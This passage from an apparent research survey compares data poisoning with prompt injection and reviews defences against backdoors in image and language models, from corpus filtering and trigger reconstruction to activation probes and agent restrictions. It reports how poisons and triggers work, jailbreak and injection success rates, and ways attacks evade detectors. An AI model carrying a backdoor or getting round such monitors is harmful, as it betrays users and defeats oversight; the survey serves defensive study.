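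A new network trained on CIFAR-10 images that were altered by at most 8/255 but kept their correct labels scored 6.25% on clean test images, down from 94.56% and worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop. In a class-targeted version, all images in a class were given features of the same other class. With changes of 4/255, this version cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%.

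Comparing the class-targeted result on CIFAR-10 with those of Ilyas and colleagues shows how much these networks depend on features that people don't notice.

| Training images | Does the visible content match the label? | Do the added features match the label? | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, random new labels | No relation | Yes | 63.3% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, new labels by a fixed rule | No | Yes | 43.7% |
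| Fowl and colleagues, correct labels | Yes | No | 7.25% |

In the last row, every label would have looked correct to a person, but the network learned almost nothing that worked on normal images because the added features taught it to associate one class's features with another class's label. The two experiments used different kinds of perturbation, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

The result replicated reasonably well. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) recreated the poison from the published code and measured 8.2% accuracy, slightly less damage than in the original.

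The method is much less useful to an outside attacker. Fowl and colleagues altered every training image in their main experiments. When they poisoned only part of the data, the network did about as well as one trained on just the clean images. The method suits someone who owns a whole collection and wants to make it worthless to people who copy it, such as a social network protecting its users' photographs. In one test, altering only the protected users' pictures cut a face recogniser's accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%.

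### Protection against one attack can help the other

The usual defence against perturbations is adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst small change to each example:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested how this affects backdoors. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the target class. In CIFAR-10, that is half of the images in that class.

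| Dataset | Accuracy on perturbed images, ordinary training | Accuracy on perturbed images, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The small classifier suggests why. With correctly labelled poison, the push on the trigger's weight starts at only 0.05, because the content already favours the target. If the perturbations added during training weaken the content until $c=0$, the push starts at 0.5 instead. A perturbation of a few brightness levels is too faint to hide the sticker. Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoors worked in a similar way.

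Weng and colleagues explain the result by arguing that adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, and that a bold sticker appearing only in one class is a robust feature. However, they also tried a trigger they describe as non-robust, which removed the blue from a small area, and adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This trigger may still be robust in the formal sense, even if people overlook it, because removing a colour usually changes pixel values by far more than the perturbations in training did.

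The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper in 2020 objected to calling this a general trade-off. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the label. The narrower claim seems right, because with false labels the sticker already worked on 98% to 100% of images after ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly have made that attack more effective.

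*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the kind of perturbation used. Training with spatial perturbations, which distort an image's geometry, made networks notably more resistant to patch-based triggers. A developer therefore can't assume that adversarial training will help or harm without testing it. *Sleeper Agents* found a different problem in language models, where adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

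### How well do language models resist attacks on their input?

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the help of more than 500 people in a public competition. The study shows that determined attackers could beat these defences, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would.

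By late 2026, models differed widely in how often hidden instructions could take control of them. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, this happened within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fifteen attacks is a small number, so even a model with a low rate could have a much higher one against someone who keeps trying. Open-weight models generally did worse, and strangers can also alter and republish them, so people who download them are more exposed to both poisoning and inference-time attacks.

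Training on known injections can make a model more resistant, but the variety of the attacks seems to matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Researchers trained one copy on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. In the worst case, the copy trained on more attacks lost control of 19 tasks, and the other lost control of 11. The test was small, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

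The researchers think both tools mostly reworded a few tricks. They built PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injections then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

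OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### Which attack is easier for whom?

A user who wants one forbidden answer has no reason to poison training data, because a successful jailbreak works immediately and requires no access beyond the chat window.

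An attacker who wants to take over a company's agent will also usually find prompt injection easier than poisoning, at least if the agent runs on one of the weaker models. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and their rare string worked only occasionally. A real attacker would still have had to get the string in front of the agent, whereas prompt injection requires only that step. Tests of the two attacks differ too much to compare success rates directly, but poisoning clearly takes more effort.

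This could change as models get better at ignoring injected instructions. A backdoor trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction, so training a model to ignore injected instructions may not stop the backdoor from activating. To find out, researchers would have to test both attacks on the same well-defended agent.

An attacker who wants to spread propaganda or advertising has to reach people without seeing their prompts. Publishing pages for chatbots to find through search is quicker, and the attacker can check the results and adjust. Poisoning the training data is slower and gives the attacker little feedback, but it also affects models that don't search the web, and its effect can last after the pages are gone.

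Poisoning is easiest for people who have access to the data or the weights, such as a contractor who writes training examples or a stranger who publishes an altered copy of an open model. They may never have access to the finished system's input, but they don't need it if the trigger is something ordinary that victims supply themselves.

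## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected and repaired?

Developers can act against poisoning before, during and after training, and while the model is in use. Before training, they try to find or neutralise the poisoned text. After training, they have to find, remove or contain the behaviour the model learned from that text.

### Filtering a web-sized corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100 million clean documents and 25,000 poisoned ones. A filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It lets 250 poisoned documents through, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models, and it discards a million clean ones. The chance that a flagged document really is poisoned is

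$$\frac{24{,}750}{24{,}750+1{,}000{,}000}\approx2.4\%$$

When poison is rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. A developer who only wants a safer corpus can delete everything flagged, since losing 1% of the clean text usually does little harm. But an investigator checking for an attack would have to read roughly 41 flagged documents for each poisoned one. The deletions can do more harm if they fall mainly on one subject. If a filter removes most of the honest discussion of a vaccine, less honest text remains to counter the false claims that get through.

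With the filter, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to get 250 documents through, or about 650,000 comments instead of 6,500 by the HALFLIFE estimate. An attacker with a copy of the filter could avoid much of this extra work by posting only text that passes it.

Provenance, the record of where a text came from, can narrow the search for poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate readers' comments from the rest of a page and drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare snapshots of a page to see what strangers have added. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post. WordPress was present on 85% of the pages with comment sections, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

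These proposals have no test results, and each would remove or penalise honest writing by ordinary users. Provenance records also do little against a contractor who poisons the examples they were hired to write, because the records would correctly show that the examples came from an approved supplier.

### Examples that stand out

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to run every example through a model and look for odd ones. Tran, Li and Mądry introduced a method of this kind, called spectral signatures, in 2018. They train a classifier on the suspect data and take its internal representation $\phi(x_i)$ of each example in a class. After subtracting the class average $\mu$, they find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centred data. Each example's score is

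$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(\phi(x_i)-\mu)\big)^2$$

They remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

The method relies on the trigger moving all the poisoned representations in the same direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class moves by a distance $\Delta$, the variance in that direction grows by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction and $\Delta=10$. With 10% poison, the variance grows by 9, so $v$ points along the shift. Poisoned examples then score 82 on average and clean ones 2. With 0.1% poison, the variance grows by only 0.1. Real data vary more in some directions than others, so $v$ would probably point somewhere else and the poisoned examples would get ordinary scores. The method also examines one class at a time, and open-ended text has no classes.

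Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the problem of rare poison by scoring each example separately. They compute the gradient that the example would produce in the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and find its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_j$. These measure how strongly the gradient acts in its main directions. With $p_j=\sigma_j/\sum_l\sigma_l$, the score is the normalised entropy

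$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues think this is because these examples push the model both to do its normal task and to learn the trigger, which spreads the update over more directions.

The tests covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The method flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. It also caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%. On datasets without any poison, it wrongly removed less than 1% of the examples in three cases but 11% in the fourth, WebQA. When 10% of WebQA was poisoned, the reported scores imply that more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean.

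A filter may not have to catch every poisoned example to stop a backdoor. An earlier method, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in WebQA, leaving fewer than 40, but the backdoor still failed.

The weakness of these tests is that every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tried to hide the poison by adding ordinary sentences to the question and putting part of the correct answer before the link. The method still caught all of it, which they attribute to the link dominating the gradient. If they are right, poison with ordinary-looking answers might not stand out. They leave open how the method would work in pretraining and whether an attacker could design poison to get a low score. Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned answers look ordinary, got past every data filter that Draganov and colleagues tested.

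### Rewriting the data

A developer can have another language model rewrite all the training documents instead of deciding which ones to throw away. To test this, Graf and colleagues poisoned 257 to 310 documents for each of several attacks and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poisoned content | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
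| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| The trigger string attached to the harmful request | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of the prompt | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so about two-thirds of the planted beliefs survived, while meaningless strings mostly disappeared. In most of the jailbreak documents, the harmful answer survived but the trigger didn't. A model trained on the rewritten text might therefore learn to comply with harmful requests in general, which would turn a backdoor into a default shift.

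Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, gave the rewriter more guidance. For each training example, their method finds similar harmless examples and shows them to the rewriter with an instruction to make the text safe. They tested it on fine-tuning data for four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the data contained one of five backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. In another, they copied an attack by Bowen and colleagues in which 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful and had no trigger. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

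| Treatment of the data | Backdoors | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| An earlier safety instruction | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Halloran and Bhatt's instruction alone | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Their instruction with harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing helped against backdoors but did little against poison without a trigger, as one would expect from Graf and colleagues' results. The harmless examples made a large difference, but even with them, the models complied with more than twice as many harmful requests as before the attack, when they complied with an average of 13.1%. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, in their mathematical model of rewriting, the extra examples make a harmless result more likely, but the proof doesn't limit how much harmful text remains.

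The rewriter could detect this poison because it was openly harmful. A claim that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus isn't unsafe, so an instruction to make the text safe doesn't cover it.

### Training many models and taking a vote

In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a defence that limits the effect of poisoned examples without having to detect them. It divides the training data into many parts, using a fixed rule to assign each example based on its own content. It then trains a classifier on each part and gives the answer that gets the most votes. An added example can land in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

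Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on an input and the result is 620 to 380. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, which narrows the lead of 240 by two. The number of votes an attacker must change even to produce a tie is

$$\frac{620-380}{2}=120$$

So fewer than 120 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. With exactly 120, the result depends on the rule for ties. This mathematical guarantee covers both backdoors and default shifts, but it applies to one input at a time and is weak when the classifiers' vote is close. A vote of 510 to 490 is safe against only nine poisoned examples.

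The guarantee also assumes the worst case, that a single poisoned example is enough to control a classifier. Souly and colleagues' smallest models needed more than 100 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, so an attacker might in practice need far more poisoned examples than the guarantee suggests.

The method is impractical for large language models. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models, each would train on only 260 million and would be much less capable than one model trained on everything. The developer would also have to store all 1,000 models and run them for every answer. Voting on free text is also hard, because two models can give the same advice in different words. The models could vote on each token instead, but all 1,000 would have to run for every token.

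### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class $t$, it looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets where the pattern goes, that together make the model assign every image to that class:

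$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term keeps the patch small. Making the model assign every image to a given class normally takes a large patch. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor, and the patch resembles its trigger.

This test assumes that the trigger is small and sits in a fixed place. It can miss a pattern spread across the whole image, and it can flag a clean model, since natural features may also work as triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such features "natural Trojans". It reports on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished models. The report describes trigger reconstruction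 as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models, though it takes a lot of computation.

Searching for a backdoor trigger is harder in text than in images. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 100 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the investigator may not know the payload either. Reese and colleagues call earlier detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

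That verdict looks too strong for simple backdoors. In 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. It looks for recurring fragments in that text and checks which of them cause unusual outputs and attention patterns. The attention check can only confirm a candidate trigger, because the unusual attention appears only when the trigger is in the input, as Lyu found in an older type of language model.

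According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code, a payload that varies from one answer to the next. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

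*ToxScreen* (2026) is a larger test, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It reports that simple token look-ups recovered some triggers that optimising a prompt didn't.

Analyzing the weights without running the model takes even less compute. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The method usually worked even when the attacker had frozen the layers it analyzes or retrained them on clean data. But when the attacker added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed both times at every penalty strength, and the backdoor worked as well as before. TrojAI also found that weight analysis is fast, but that it works best on small models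 and much worse on large, complex ones.

### Catching the payload as it happens

Monitoring a model's internal activity can catch a backdoor in use without identifying its trigger. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the *Sleeper Agents* models. Their probe needs only a pair of contrasting texts, such as opposite answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the model's internal states for the two texts, the score for a new input with state $h$ is

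$$s=(h_1-h_2)\cdot h$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen input on which the model is about to misbehave has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

It is uncertain whether this detection method would work for a backdoor that a model acquired naturally. The researchers trained these models on many clear examples of switching from good to bad behaviour, which may have created an unusually strong internal signal. A few poisoned documents in a huge corpus might leave a weaker one. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work showing that this kind of detection is brittle and depends heavily on the poison rate.

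The base-rate problem also applies to rare triggers. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger, and the company sets the probe to catch 99% of those requests with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would get about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught. The company could use the probe to select requests for a second automatic check, but could not rely on the probe alone to identify attacks.

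### A bias has no trigger to find

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried a publicly released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned to favour certain names in particular tasks. The models had no explicit trigger, and the scanner flagged none of them. Their median detection score was 0.14, compared with a median of 0.17 for eight clean models and a score of 0.86 for a model with an ordinary backdoor. Any threshold low enough to flag one of the poisoned models would also have flagged a clean one, because the highest clean score was above the highest poisoned score.

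Yet pieces of the biased content appeared in the text the scanner extracted from all 18 models. The scanner did not flag them because it was searching for a trigger. A person reading the same text might have noticed that a name kept turning up.

Trigger reconstruction and reading triggers from the weights address only backdoors, not default shifts. A developer can reduce default shifts by checking sources, by guided rewriting if the poison is openly harmful, or by partition voting where it is practical. To find a default shift in a finished model, the developer has to examine the model's ordinary behaviour.

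Such an audit needs many answers. Suppose a clean model recommends brand A 50% of the time and the poisoned one 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,600 answers from each model. The auditor also has to know which brands to ask about, because testing 10,000 topics at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms on average even if nobody had poisoned anything. There may also be no clean model to compare with.

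An audit can sometimes reveal a clumsy backdoor. *ToxScreen* reports that some backdoored models scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and that models became broadly easier to jailbreak.

### Removing a backdoor

If an investigator has reconstructed the trigger, the developer can repair the model fairly directly through a form of unlearning. The developer adds the trigger to ordinary inputs, pairs them with the correct answers and trains the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger. If the reconstruction is incomplete, part of the backdoor may still work. Reese and colleagues say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

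A developer who doesn't have the trigger has to use more general methods. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on a 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The comparison covered five kinds of backdoor, each with two possible payloads, one that made the model refuse ordinary requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones. The table gives average attack success rates.

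| Defence | Refusal payload | Jailbreak payload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (rounding the weights) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

CROW fine-tunes the model so that small disturbances have less effect as they pass from one layer to the next. CleanGen compares the model with a second one during text generation, without changing its weights. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces the token.

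The table above uses the undefended jailbreak rate of 84.2% from the paper's main jailbreak results, and against that baseline only CleanGen helped. The paper's comparison of defences instead gives an undefended rate of 96.1%, which makes every defence look somewhat useful, but the figures behind that average are identical to the paper's results for a different task, sentiment classification.

CleanGen also worked better than its 42.2% compliance rate suggests. The backdoored models complied with 33.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so CleanGen removed about four-fifths of the trigger's effect.

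A backdoor that makes a model refuse is easier to suppress than one that jailbreaks it, probably because the refusal is always much the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues tested CleanGen against a backdoor that outputs a fixed malicious link, and the attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. Halloran and Bhatt tested CleanGen against jailbreak backdoors in four newer models and measured an average attack success rate of 49.0%.

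This protection can make a model less accurate and slower. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on one dataset, CleanGen cut the share of correct answers from above 60% to 34% or less. They counted only exact matches, so some of the drop may come from correct answers that were worded differently. *BackdoorLLM* had found no loss of quality, but it measured perplexity, which may not reveal wrong answers. CleanGen also lengthened one of Halloran and Bhatt's test runs from under 5 minutes to 34, almost entirely because the model took longer to answer.

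Targeted latent adversarial training works more directly against an unknown backdoor. It disturbs the model's internal states instead of its input text, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer only has to find a disturbance that has a similar effect to the trigger, without knowing the trigger's words. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

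*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defence in which the developer plants its own triggers and then neutralises them to try to weaken the attacker's trigger as well. Afterwards, average attention to the attacker's trigger fell from 0.37 to 0.28 in a Llama 2 model and from 0.48 to 0.43 in a Qwen3 model. The models evidently still detected the trigger, but that doesn't mean they still produced the payload.

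### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Some defences check each input while the model is in use. ONION removes words that make a sentence less probable, on the assumption that a trigger looks out of place. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on WebQA, it cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 84.6% to 5.9%. But when the trigger was a biblical style of writing, the rate fell only from 99.0% to 92.6%, since no single word was out of place. On another dataset, even the rare-word attack still worked 96.4% of the time. Across the tests, ONION lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points because it removed useful words too.

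A company can instead restrict what an agent can do. If the agent can contact only approved servers, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted can't make it fetch the attacker's script, even if nobody knows that the model has a backdoor. Similarly, an agent without access to private credentials can't send them to anyone, which would stop the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues studied. These restrictions work even against a cryptographic backdoor that no test of the model could find, and they also limit the damage from prompt injection.

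Restrictions on an agent's actions work only if the harmful action is one the agent doesn't need for its job. A coding agent has to be able to write code, so they won't stop it from adding a security hole. A person or a separate tool has to review the code, and a reviewing model built on the same weights might have the same backdoor. Restrictions don't help with a biased recommendation either, because the harm is in the text of the answer.
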